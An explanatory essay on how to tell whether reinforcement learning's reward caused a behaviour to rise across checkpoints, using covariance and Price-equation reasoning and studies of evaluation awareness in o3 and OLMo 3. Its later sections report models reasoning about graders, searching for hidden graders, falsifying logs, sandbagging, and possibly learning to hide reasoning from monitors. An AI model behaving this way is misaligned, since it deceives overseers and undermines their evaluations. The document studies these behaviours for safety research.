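# Whether a behaviour that rises across training checkpoints was selected by the training signal

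## What it means to say that training selected a behaviour

Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. While OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 on capability tasks, the share of outputs on these tests in which the model's written reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) reports that this stretch of training contained no alignment tests.

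When a behaviour becomes more frequent across checkpoints, a natural reading is that training "selected" it, meaning that outputs showing the behaviour earned more reward, so training made them more frequent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cautiously favour this reading, writing that large-scale reinforcement learning on capable models "might convergently select for metagaming", their word for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. This is a causal claim, and a difference between two percentages cannot establish it. What would make it true depends on how training changes a model and on what "selected" means.

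### Checkpoints and behaviour rates

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training changes the weights in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during training so that they or others can later run the model as it was at that point.

To measure how often a checkpoint shows a behaviour, researchers take a fixed set of prompts, sample several outputs for each because outputs vary by chance, and have a person or another language model judge each output. The behaviour rate is the share of outputs that show the behaviour. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measured how often an open model from the Allen Institute for AI showed verbalised evaluation awareness, which is written reasoning that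 raises the possibility of a test. The study used 444 prompts, most of them harmful requests or attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and sampled eight outputs for each. An output counted if the judge could quote a passage that showed the awareness.

How often a judge model finds evaluation awareness depends heavily on its instructions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, scored the same outputs twice with the same judge model and two rubrics. On the post-trained versions of OLMo 3, the judge found evaluation awareness in about 3–6% of outputs under the strict rubric and 57–67% under the loose one. Between two versions of the larger OLMo 3 model, two training stages apart, the strict rate rose from 3.4% to 6.1% while the loose rate fell from 63.9% to 59.8%. Heidari and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements and found that the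 loose rubric mostly caught reasoning about an assigned role, with no mention of a test, which is a good reason to trust the strict figures more.

### What each kind of training does to the weights

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, developers usually apply some mix of three methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains them plainly.

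In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives example answers, and each update raises the probability of the tokens in them. This makes whatever the examples contain more likely, including habits that nobody chose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, so what it reinforces depends on how the two answers differ. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, for instance against the known solution of a maths problem, and the update makes the answers that passed more likely. Because the model has no example answers to copy, RLVR can reinforce only what it already writes at least occasionally.

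Developers can save checkpoints throughout training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the small open model OLMo 2, saved one every 1,000 updates during SFT, every 500 updates during DPO and every 200 steps during RLVR.

Suppose a company uses RLVR to train a model on maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a fixed set of test problems, 10% of the model's solutions contain the sentence "Let me double-check" when RLVR begins, and 30% do when it ends.

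The company uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each step, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Suppose it writes eight, and the program scores two as correct, so the average reward is 0.25. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which is about +1.73 for the two correct solutions and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. Clipping limits how much a single round of updates changes the model. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction of its advantage, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. If all eight solutions are correct,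 or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group has no effect on the update.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token in an output carries the same advantage. If a correct solution contains "Let me double-check", the update makes that sentence more likely, along with the algebra that produced the answer. To a first approximation, the sentence's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with the advantage, and the covariance doesn't show whether the sentence helped or was merely present.

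### Four claims

Someone who sees double-checking rise from 10% to 30% and concludes that training selected it might mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest of these claims is that the rise is real, meaning that the measured rate rose because the later checkpoint is more prone to write the sentence. Fresh samples from both checkpoints, with the same prompts, settings and judge, would refute this if they gave roughly equal rates. So would evidence that the measurement conditions had changed, for instance that the company had raised the limit on output length after the first measurement, in which many solutions were cut off before the point where the sentence usually appears.

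The next claim is that there was a training effect, meaning that the rate would not have risen if the company had skipped RLVR. If both checkpoints come from the RLVR stage and the measurement is sound, this claim is hard to dispute, because only the updates change the weights. It is less certain when the measurements are further apart. If the company had measured only before SFT and after RLVR, finding that the rate was already 30% at a checkpoint between the two stages would refute the claim.

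A training effect need not have anything to do with the reward. There was a signal effect if the rate would not have risen with the same problems, number of steps and update rule but a reward that carried no information about the solutions. The company can test this with a control run, a second training run that differs in only one factor. Chen and colleagues define a suitable reward, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability, independent of the prompt and the output. If runs with this random reward also climb to 30%, the claim of a signal effect is false. If they reliably end at 18%, the signal accounts for at most part of the rise. The control is worth running even though the advantages average out to zero under a random reward, because Chen and colleagues recount that one team reported striking gains in maths scores after training certain models this way. Other researchers have disputed both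 the gains and the explanation.

The strongest claim, direct selection, is that the rate of double-checking would not have risen if double-checking had made no difference to the reward, other features of the solution being equal. Those features include how careful the solution was up to that point and how it was laid out. They do not include errors that the model corrects because it double-checked, since those corrections are how double-checking would raise the reward. To test the claim, the company could take half-finished solutions from checkpoints during the rise, insert the sentence into one copy of each, block it in another, and let the model complete both. If the same share of each set ends in a correct answer, the sentence was not raising the reward and direct selection is refuted.

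There could still be a signal effect despite that result. Perhaps careful solutions are more often correct and also more often contain the sentence, so the reward drove the rise indirectly, by favouring carefulness. Much disagreement over whether training "selected" a behaviour arises because the word can mean either a signal effect or direct selection. Training selected the double-checking sentence only in the first sense.

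Sometimes the gap hardly matters. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, shows precise instruction-following improving across the post-training stages, with the largest gain in the final reinforcement-learning stage. The developers trained the model on instruction-following tasks, so the reward depended on much the same thing they measured. In the o3 run, nothing in training corresponded so closely to the behaviour that rose.

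### The rival explanations

Six other accounts can explain all or part of a rise:

- Changed measurement: the prompts, the sampling settings or the judge differed between the two readings.
- Drift: chance in which outputs the model sampled moved the weights one way, and a repeat of the run might move them the other way.
- Optimiser bias: the update rule itself, for example through clipping, makes some outputs likelier whatever the reward favours.
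- Correlated selection: the behaviour accompanies something else that earns reward.
- Transfer: the behaviour changed on prompts or in settings where it never earned reward, because of training elsewhere.
- Inherited data: the model learned the behaviour from example texts that already contained it.

These explanations challenge different parts of the claim that the training signal selected the behaviour. If the measurement changed, the behaviour may not have risen at all. Under drift or optimiser bias, training caused the rise but the training signal did not. Under correlated selection, the signal caused the rise, but only by selecting something correlated with the behaviour. Transfer is compatible with direct selection if that selection happened in a different setting. Any explanation in which reward produced o3's awareness of alignment tests must include transfer, because the run had no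 alignment tests in which to reward it.

It is easy to overlook data inherited from another model when focusing on rewards. Bharadwaj and Kirk took 6,735 safety-related prompts from OLMo 3's training data and found that 21% of the SFT example answers, written by DeepSeek-R1, already verbalised evaluation awareness. A model that imitates those answers will pick up the behaviour without any reward for it.

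### Checkpoints of one run and successive releases

Many reported rises compare released models rather than checkpoints. Two releases from the same company may differ in pretraining data, size, example answers, rewards, length of training, and the instructions the company puts before every conversation. Any of these differences can change how often a behaviour occurs.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit grew over later releases. The company eventually traced much of it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose. But the figures from user traffic were a poor guide to training. The rate for GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped in mid-March 2026 because OpenAI withdrew the personality from the product, which changed the mix of conversations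 but not the reward that had shaped the model.

Comparisons between releases provide some evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, argues that evaluation awareness is emergent and not an accident of badly specified training tasks. Part of the evidence is that evaluation awareness rose during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and ended near the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. This is evidence against a fault peculiar to one procedure. It is weaker evidence against causes the two models may well share, such as similar pretraining text or overlapping training tasks, and it doesn't show whether the reward caused the behaviour in either model.

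Occasionally, comparing two releases is nearly as informative as comparing two checkpoints. According to Bharadwaj and Kirk, OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same base model and the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning data, and differ only in that the second had about three more weeks of RLVR. Verbalised evaluation awareness roughly doubled from the first to the second. This strongly supports a training effect of the extra RLVR. It doesn't establish a signal effect, because the extra weeks also added more of RLVR's other influences on the model, including clipping and chance.

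Checkpoints from one model family also don't always form a single training sequence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes how the OLMo 3 models split after a shared round of SFT, with the "Instruct" models getting a further round on data that the "Think" models never see. A difference between a Think checkpoint and an Instruct checkpoint is therefore a difference between branches. Training conditions can also change within a branch. In the OLMo 2 study, RLVR ran in two stages on different sets of problems, so a rise that begins at the start of the second stage may be due more to the new problems than to the additional steps.

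### Why the answer matters

The cause of the rise determines whether changing the reward would remove the behaviour. If the maths company's model double-checks because double-checking earns reward, the rise would not occur in a run that didn't reward it. If the double-checking sentence only accompanies careful work, the company has no reward for double-checking to remove, so it would have to penalise the sentence or stop rewarding the careful work it wants. If optimiser bias caused the rise, a new reward would change little and the company should look at the update rule. If the behaviour came from inherited data, the company should look at the example answers.

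OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and also filtered out training data that contained them, since outputs from earlier models had been included in the examples for later ones. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex, its coding product, telling the model to avoid them. Saying that training selected a behaviour is a claim about what would have happened if the reward had been different from the start. Removing the reward later stops further reinforcement, but the behaviour remains in the weights and in any outputs that developers have reused as training data.

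A wrong diagnosis could do more harm in the case of evaluation awareness. If particular training tasks reward reasoning about the grader, developers can find and repair those tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers penalise the written reasoning instead, the model may get better at avoiding detection. The measured rate would then fall even if evaluation awareness had not.

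## Theory: how a reward changes the rate of a behaviour

How much one update raises a behaviour depends on how common the behaviour already is and how much higher outputs that show it score than outputs that don't. A short derivation gives a formula for this in an idealised model. The formula explains how a behaviour can rise without being rewarded itself. Real networks depart from it in ways that correspond to several of the rival explanations.

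### The covariance formula

Take a single prompt and suppose the model has a separate probability for each output it could write. Training can then change any one of them without disturbing the rest, except that they must still add up to 1. Researchers call the model's rule for assigning these probabilities its policy. Chen and colleagues approximate a GRPO step, token by token, with an update that looks like this when written for whole outputs:

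new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × advantage)

The step size η is a small positive number. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results of the multiplication must be divided by their sum to add up to 1 again. Before this rescaling, with η = 0.1, an advantage of +1 raises an output's probability by about 10.5%, and an advantage of −1 lowers it by about 9.5%.

Now let B be 1 for outputs that show the behaviour and 0 for the others, let A be the advantage, and let E[ ] stand for an average over outputs, weighted by their old probabilities. The behaviour rate p is E[B], and after the update

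new p = E[B × exp(ηA)] / E[exp(ηA)]

If ηA is small, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA. Advantages average zero, because each is a score minus the average score, so the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the top is close to p + η × E[BA]. When A averages zero, E[BA] is the covariance of B and A, and therefore

change in p ≈ η × Cov(B, A)

The covariance is easier to interpret after splitting the outputs into those with the behaviour, whose mean advantage is a₁, and those without it, whose mean advantage is a₀. Then E[BA] = p × a₁. Since the overall average, p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀, is zero, subtracting it from a₁ changes nothing and leaves a₁ = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀). So

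change in p ≈ η × p(1 − p) × (a₁ − a₀)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of B. It is largest when half of the outputs show the behaviour and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a reward changes the rate of a very rare behaviour slowly.

Both averages come from outputs for the same prompt. If a model double-checks more on easy problems, double-checking will be more common among its correct solutions overall, but this association doesn't make the update favour double-checking, because GRPO subtracts each problem's average reward.

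### A behaviour that helps

Return to the company that trains a model on maths problems, where 10% of solutions at first contain "Let me double-check". Suppose that 60% of those solutions are correct, against 50% of the others, and that η is 0.1. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the average reward, a₁ − a₀ is 0.1, and

change in p ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009

which is 0.09 of a percentage point per update. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.5 at these success rates, which would double the rise for the same η.)

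Each update adds η(a₁ − a₀), or 0.01, to the log-odds of the behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)). After 100 updates, the log-odds have risen from −2.2 to −1.2, which takes the rate from 10% to about 23%. This increase is more than 100 times the 0.09 percentage points added by the first update, because p(1 − p) grows as the behaviour spreads.

This projection assumes that training changes only how often the model double-checks, so the success rates stay at 60% and 50%. If the company instead trained repeatedly on one problem, and each possible solution was either right or wrong, the updates would favour correct solutions with and without the sentence. Nearly all solutions would soon be correct, the gap in success would close, and the rate of double-checking would level off just below 12%. The first update is the same in both cases, so predicting a long rise requires knowing how the covariance changes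 during the run as well as its value at the start.

### A behaviour that comes along with something else

Now suppose double-checking has no effect on correctness. Half of the model's solutions have a careful style, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. The sentence appears in 20% of the careful solutions and in no others, so its overall rate is again 10%.

Solutions with the sentence are all careful, so 60% of them are correct. Solutions without it are a mixture of careful and careless ones, and 54.4% of them are correct. The gap is 5.6 points and

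change in p ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.056 = 0.0005

The useless sentence rises by about 0.05 percentage points per update, a little over half as fast as the useful one did. If the success rates stay fixed, it reaches about 15% after 100 updates. It can never pass 20% this way, because by then every solution is careful.

The sentence can become more common even if it makes solutions less likely to succeed. If it lowered the success rate of careful solutions from 60% to 57%, they would still succeed more often than the average solution, at 54.7%, and the sentence's rate would at first rise by about 0.02 of a point per update. The rate would start to fall once enough solutions were careful for the average to pass 57%.

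Philosophers of biology distinguish these cases as selection *for* a trait and selection *of* a trait. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines selection for a trait as occurring when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. His example is a toy that sifts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, only red marbles get through. There is selection of red marbles because the toy selects for roundness, but there is no selection for redness.

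Direct selection of a behaviour is what Sober calls selection for it, whereas a positive a₁ − a₀ establishes only selection of it. This difference is positive for both the useful and the useless sentence, so someone who saw only the rewards and the rising rate could not tell them apart. Comparing solutions of the same style would distinguish them, because the useless sentence makes no difference to the reward among careful solutions, but this requires knowing to hold style fixed.

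Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that if two traits always occur together, there cannot be selection for one and not the other, because natural selection has no mind to tell them apart. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers with the example of hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise. Whether the pumping or the noise helps an animal survive is a causal fact, and a mindless process can depend on it. An experimenter could in principle find out which one helps by muffling the sound in some animals and stopping the pumping in others.

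Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that natural selection cannot distinguish a trait that helps from one that merely accompanies it. A GRPO update has the same limitation, because it applies the same advantage to every token in a solution. Sober's reply to them also applies here. Whether the sentence changes the final answer is still a matter of fact, and the company can find out by inserting and blocking the sentence. Reading the grading program would not be enough, because the program checks only the final answer, and a sentence it never examines may still help the model reach the right one.

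Sober notes that evolutionary biologists have long recognised that traits can spread by association. In genetic hitchhiking, a useless or even harmful gene becomes common because it is close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome. Sexual reproduction eventually separates the two genes by shuffling them, and sampling can separate a language model's behaviours in a similar way. Because 80% of the careful solutions lack the sentence, training can favour carefulness without it, and will do so if the sentence is harmful. If every careful solution contained the sentence, training could not separate the two.

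### The Price equation

The covariance formula is a special case of an equation that George Price derived while working on evolutionary theory. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, states it for any two collections in which each member of the later one descends from a member of the earlier one:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E[w × Δz]

Here z is the value of some trait in a parent, such as the size of its antlers. The parent's fitness, w, is the factor by which its share of the population grows, so w averages 1. Δz is the difference between the offspring's value and the parent's. The covariance is the selection term, the change that occurs because some parents leave more offspring than others. E[w × Δz] is the transmission term, the change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents.

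To apply the Price equation to a policy, we can treat each possible output as a parent before the update and as its own offspring afterwards. Its fitness, w, is its new probability divided by its old one, which is close to 1 + ηA, and its character is B. The transmission term is zero because an update can't change whether a given text contains the sentence. The change in the behaviour's rate is therefore Cov(w, B), or approximately η × Cov(B, A).

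The transmission term matters when the units are groups of outputs. Suppose the units are careful and careless solutions, and the sentence appears in 20% of the careful ones and none of the careless ones. The rise of 0.05 percentage points in the example is then a selection term, because careful solutions became a larger share of outputs. If something else in training also raised the sentence's frequency within careful solutions from 20% to 21%, the transmission term would add 0.5 percentage points. With single outputs as the units, that increase would also belong to the selection term. How much of a rise counts as selection therefore depends partly on the choice of unit. A change of measurement can also appear as transmission. If a new judge labels the same texts differently, Δz is no longer zero, and the measured rate changes even though the policy has not changed.

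Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and does not predict what a population will do. Estimating w for each output from two checkpoints and calculating Cov(w, B) therefore cannot show that selection caused the rise. With a fixed judge and single outputs as units, Cov(w, B) equals the whole rise, whatever caused it. Frank (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, and states that w always describes the actual change in frequencies. It therefore includes the effects of chance and clipping on those frequencies.

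The version with the advantage in it is useful because it can be wrong. It replaces the growth that occurred with the growth that the reward should have produced, and a researcher can compare the two. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) argues that such decompositions only describe change until someone adds assumptions about what would have happened if one factor had varied and the others had not. For a reward, a control run can test those assumptions.

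### What a real update rule changes

Since a₁ = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀), the formula simplifies to a change in p of about η × p × a₁. A behaviour therefore becomes more common as long as the outputs that show it score above the average for all outputs. In evolutionary game theory this is called replicator dynamics, where each strategy's share of a population grows or shrinks in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the average payoff.

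Ordinary policy-gradient training changes the weights in the direction that most increases the expected reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares it with the exponential update for a softmax policy, which converts a score for each option into a probability, as a language model does for tokens. The exponential update is the step-by-step counterpart of replicator dynamics. The ordinary gradient multiplies each option's advantage by the option's current probability, so rare options gain even more slowly than under the exponential update.

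If a model only chooses whether to double-check, and starts at a rate of 10% with the same success rates and step size, the first update raises the rate by about 0.016 of a point instead of 0.09. With many possible outputs, even the direction can differ. If a behaviour includes one common wording with a small positive advantage and many rare wordings with large negative advantages, the covariance formula could predict a fall where the ordinary gradient produces a rise.

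*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model that mixes several fixed strategies. Ordinary gradient training eventually eliminates every strategy that earns less than the highest reward. Among strategies that tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the initially more common to the less common grows, whereas under replicator dynamics it would stay constant. A behaviour can therefore grow relative to an equally rewarded alternative because it was more common at the start.

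Researchers have checked the same algebra against real training runs using entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. If B is the logarithm of an output's probability, entropy falls by about η × Cov(log-probability, advantage). *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives this formula for the natural policy gradient, a variant that follows replicator dynamics. For the ordinary gradient, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a version in which the advantage is again multiplied by the probability.

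The formula fits experimental results poorly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared covariances of this kind with the entropy changes in training and found generally small rank correlations. It suggests this is because the derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which is not the optimiser used in practice. Chen and colleagues found that entropy changed under random rewards, although the formula implies that it stays constant. They attribute the change mainly to clipping.

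The covariance and the entropy change both fluctuate a good deal from step to step, so covariances summed over thousands of steps might still predict the direction of a large change, even though the two are only weakly correlated. But because the correlation is weak, a positive covariance at a single checkpoint is weak evidence that a large rise will follow.

### Prompts where training gave no reward

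The idealised model has separate probabilities for every prompt, but a network computes all of them from the same weights. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) separates an update into two steps. The reward determines how the scores of the possible tokens should change on the current prompt, and the structure of the network determines which weight changes will produce that result. Those weight changes also alter the scores on every other prompt that depends on the same weights.

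To find the effect on an untrained prompt, let J be the expected reward on the training prompts and p* the behaviour rate on the untrained one. The gradient of J is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast J rises as that weight increases. Ordinary gradient training changes each weight by η times its entry in the list. The gradient of p* is the corresponding list for p*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives

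change in p* ≈ η × (gradient of p*) · (gradient of J)

The rate of a behaviour on an untrained prompt rises if the weight changes that increase reward on the training prompts also, on balance, increase the behaviour on the untrained prompt. The model does not need to have been rewarded for an output to the untrained prompt, or even to have produced one.

Suppose the company's model has three weights. One sets its general tendency to double-check, and the other two adjust that tendency for algebra and geometry problems. The log-odds of double-checking on either subject are the general weight plus the adjustment for that subject, and both rates start at 10%. The company trains only on algebra, with the success rates and step size of the first example. An update increases the general and algebra weights equally, which raises the rate of double-checking in algebra by about 0.016 of a point. The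 rate in geometry rises by about 0.008 of a point, through the general weight alone.

The gradient of J covers everything that would increase the reward, so the behaviour that rises on the untrained prompt may be quite different from the one that earned reward in training. This resembles pleiotropy in biology, where one gene affects two traits, so selection for one trait also spreads the other. The useless sentence is closer to genetic hitchhiking because it appeared in the same solutions as the careful style, whereas two behaviours linked by shared weights need never appear in the same output.

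If reward caused the rise in o3's awareness of alignment tests, it did so through shared weights. In that case, the changes that increased reward on capability tasks must, over the run as a whole, also have made the model more likely to identify an alignment test. This could be because training rewarded reasoning about graders on the capability tasks, or because it rewarded something broader, such as thorough analysis of the prompt. A rising rate on the alignment tests is consistent with either explanation, and also with drift or optimiser bias, because shared weights spread the effects of those to untrained prompts too.

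Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately produced a clear case of transfer. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, on 1,500 transcripts that mixed two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt was labelled "Distribution: A" and refused if it was labelled "Distribution: B". "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After fine-tuning, the model introduced itself as each character about half the time.

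The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the name the model used. Across five runs with different random seeds, the model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero because, as Alice, it refused them. This training included no B-labelled questions, so it could not have rewarded those refusals. The same pattern appeared in three other models and in a version where the characters reasoned in different languages instead of having different names.

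Training directly selected the phrase "I am Alice" on A-labelled questions, so it was not a hitchhiker there, even though the grader ignored it. When the researchers started the model's answer with one name or the other, the name determined whether the model went on to answer or refuse. Introducing itself as Alice therefore raised the reward on A-labelled questions. The refusals on B-labelled questions are transfer.

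The covariance formula does work here if the units are the two characters rather than single outputs. Alice earned more reward than the other character on A-labelled questions and refused B-labelled ones, so refusals rose as Alice's share grew. The fine-tuning deliberately created that link, so the experiment shows that reward can spread an unrewarded behaviour to untrained prompts, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

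### Chance in the updates

Each update uses a limited sample of outputs, so its direction is partly random. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) calculates how much, for a model trained with the natural policy gradient to choose between two options with noisy rewards. It splits the change in the probability x of one option into a systematic part and a random part, an approach physicists call drift-diffusion. "Drift" here means the systematic part, but in the list of rival explanations it means the random part, as it does in biology.

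With learning rate α and average rewards r₁ and r₂, the systematic change per update is

α × x(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2) × (1 − 2x) × m

and the variance of the random change is approximately α² × x(1 − x) × d, where m and d are positive numbers that depend mainly on how noisy the rewards are. Fabbricatore and Palyulin point out that this closely resembles the Kimura equation, which describes how the frequency of a gene changes under selection, mutation and random genetic drift. The term with r₁ − r₂ is selection and matches the covariance formula. The random part corresponds to genetic drift, which is stronger in small populations, and a lower learning rate has much the same effect as a larger population.

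In the double-checking example, with α = 0.1 and rewards that are 1 or 0 about equally often, m and d are both about 0.25. If the company updated the model after every solution, the random change would typically be about 1.5 points per update, much larger than the systematic change of 0.09 points. If it averaged over 1,000 independent solutions per update, the random change would be about 0.05 points. Random changes partly cancel over time while systematic ones accumulate, so after 100 such updates, selection would have raised the rate of double-checking by about 13 points, and chance would typically have shifted it by less than one. Drift is therefore a serious alternative explanation when batches are small, the learning rate is high, or the rise is only a point or so.

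Fabbricatore and Palyulin liken the term with m to mutation. It pushes x towards 50%, so it raises any behaviour that fewer than half of the outputs show, even if the two options receive the same reward. At a rate of 10% and with one solution per update, the push is 0.1 of a point, slightly more than selection provides. With 1,000 solutions per update, it shrinks to 0.0001 of a point. Although the push comes from noise, it has an expected direction, so it is an optimiser bias and not drift.

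Drift is harder to recognise in a network because many prompts share the same weights. An unlucky batch changes weights that affect many prompts, so the behaviour may shift in the same direction on all of them. Measuring more prompts estimates the rate more precisely but does not average out this random shift, so any statistical test of a rising series needs to account for it.

### How far the comparison with evolution holds

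According to Gardner, any case of selection must have units, an arena in which they compete, a character that varies among them, and a target, which is the measure of success that the character may be associated with. In the idealised model, the units are the possible outputs, the arena is the set of all outputs to one prompt, the character is the behaviour, and the target is the factor by which an output's probability grows. This factor can't be negative, so the target can't be the advantage A, which is sometimes negative, but it can be exp(ηA), suitably rescaled.

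A network contains no such population. During training it writes a handful of outputs for each prompt, the update uses them, and only the weights carry over to the next step. Frank's 2025 paper offers a way to keep the mathematics without the population. If one imagines a population of slightly different sets of weights and lets the differences shrink to nothing, the covariances in the Price equation turn into gradients and the equation describes changes to a single set of weights:

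change in weights = M × f + b + ξ

The force f is usually the gradient of performance. M rescales it, and in evolution M is the covariance matrix of the traits, which reflects the variation available to selection. The bias b includes momentum, which keeps many optimisers moving in the direction of earlier updates, and ξ is noise. These terms separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the optimiser and of chance. The separation is imperfect because the optimiser can also alter M, and so change which behaviours a given reward increases most.

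The comparison with natural selection is weakest for inheritance. Offspring resemble their parents because they receive copies of their parents' genes, but a model's outputs have no offspring. The chance that a model writes something similar again depends on its weights, which every output in the batch helped to change. A text the model has never written can become more likely because similar texts earned reward. Kin selection is a partial counterpart in biology. Gardner describes it as splitting the association between a trait and fitness into the effect of an individual's own trait and the effect of its relatives' traits. In a network, the "relatives" of an output are all the outputs that depend on the same weights, including responses to unrelated prompts, and nobody can list them in advance.

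The comparison therefore gives little support for inferring from a behaviour's spread that the reward favoured it. Biologists are wary of inferring selection from spread even though inheritance is well understood, and those who study molecular evolution often use change without selection as their null hypothesis. For a training run, the corresponding null hypothesis is that the behaviour would have risen as much under a reward that carried no information about the outputs.

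## Observation: rates measured across the checkpoints of a training run

Two studies measured evaluation awareness across training checkpoints, one in OpenAI's o3 and the other in the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, and both found that it rose during reinforcement learning. The researchers also varied the prompts, examined training data and looked for changes in how the models wrote. These checks rule out several rival explanations, especially those about measurement. Neither study includes a control run or a record of the rewards given to outputs during training, so neither can show that the reward caused the rise.

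### Metagaming in o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of o3's reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before the model had any safety or alignment training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. Their alignment tests, taken from an earlier paper by Schoen and colleagues, tempt the model to misbehave. Log Falsification tests whether a model that has to record values above a permitted threshold falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. Impossible Coding Task tests whether the model claims to have solved a software problem that has no solution.

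The rise from 2% to 20.6% occurred on these alignment tests. On capability tests, which were internal OpenAI datasets of hard engineering tasks, the share of outputs that identified an alignment test stayed at zero throughout. The model had therefore not simply learned to call every task an alignment test. The zero rate also suggests that the judge was not flagging any reasoning in the style of the later checkpoints, since it would then have flagged some on the capability tests too.

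Metagaming, the broader category, rose on both kinds of test. It includes reasoning about whether hidden tests will run on submitted code or whether a monitor can see a tool call. Such reasoning counts even if the model doesn't conclude that it is in a test or is wrong about what the grader wants. In the five alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, almost every output that showed awareness of an alignment test also counted as metagaming. The few exceptions looked like mistakes by the grading model.

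The rise on capability tests fits the idea that training rewarded the model for reasoning about graders on such tests, and that this habit carried over to alignment tests, where the model sometimes shows it by naming the test.

### Length, ability and incentive

Longer reasoning offers more opportunities to mention a grader. If a model has a 2% chance of doing so in every 1,000 tokens, about 18% of its 10,000-token outputs will mention one. A tenfold increase in length could therefore produce most of the rise in o3 without any change in the rate per token. In the Log Falsification test, however, the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant while the share of outputs with metagaming climbed steadily, so length can't explain the rise there. It may still explain part of the rise in other tests.

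Another possibility is that o3 became better at recognising tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that when they showed the model records of past tasks and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over this period. They suggest that the model's tendency to bring up testing changed, but its ability to recognise tests did not. This is reasonable, although answering a direct question about a finished task is not quite the same skill as noticing a test while working on it.

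The most informative check uses Sandbagging QA, where "sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly. The prompt tells the model that it is in an evaluation. In the default version, the prompt adds that a score above some threshold will block the model's deployment. In the counterfactual version, a score *below* the threshold will block it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured evaluation awareness using a wide range of definitions, and found that it rose significantly over training only in the default version.

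Because the two prompts differ so little, this comparison rules out explanations that would affect both. A more lenient judge, or a growing tendency to use the word "evaluation", would have raised the measured awareness in both versions. The model had instead become more inclined to reason about the evaluation when a good score carried a penalty, which looks more like a response to incentives than a verbal habit. But the comparison only shows that the finished checkpoint is sensitive to incentives in a prompt, not which part of training made it so. The conflict between scoring well and being deployed might also simply make the default version more puzzling, which would give the model more to reason about.

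The model's actions changed as well as its words. Over the run, it more often searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there, which is hard to attribute to a change in writing style. Its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of the tests. In one test, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its earlier answers, it reasoned about oversight more as the run went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

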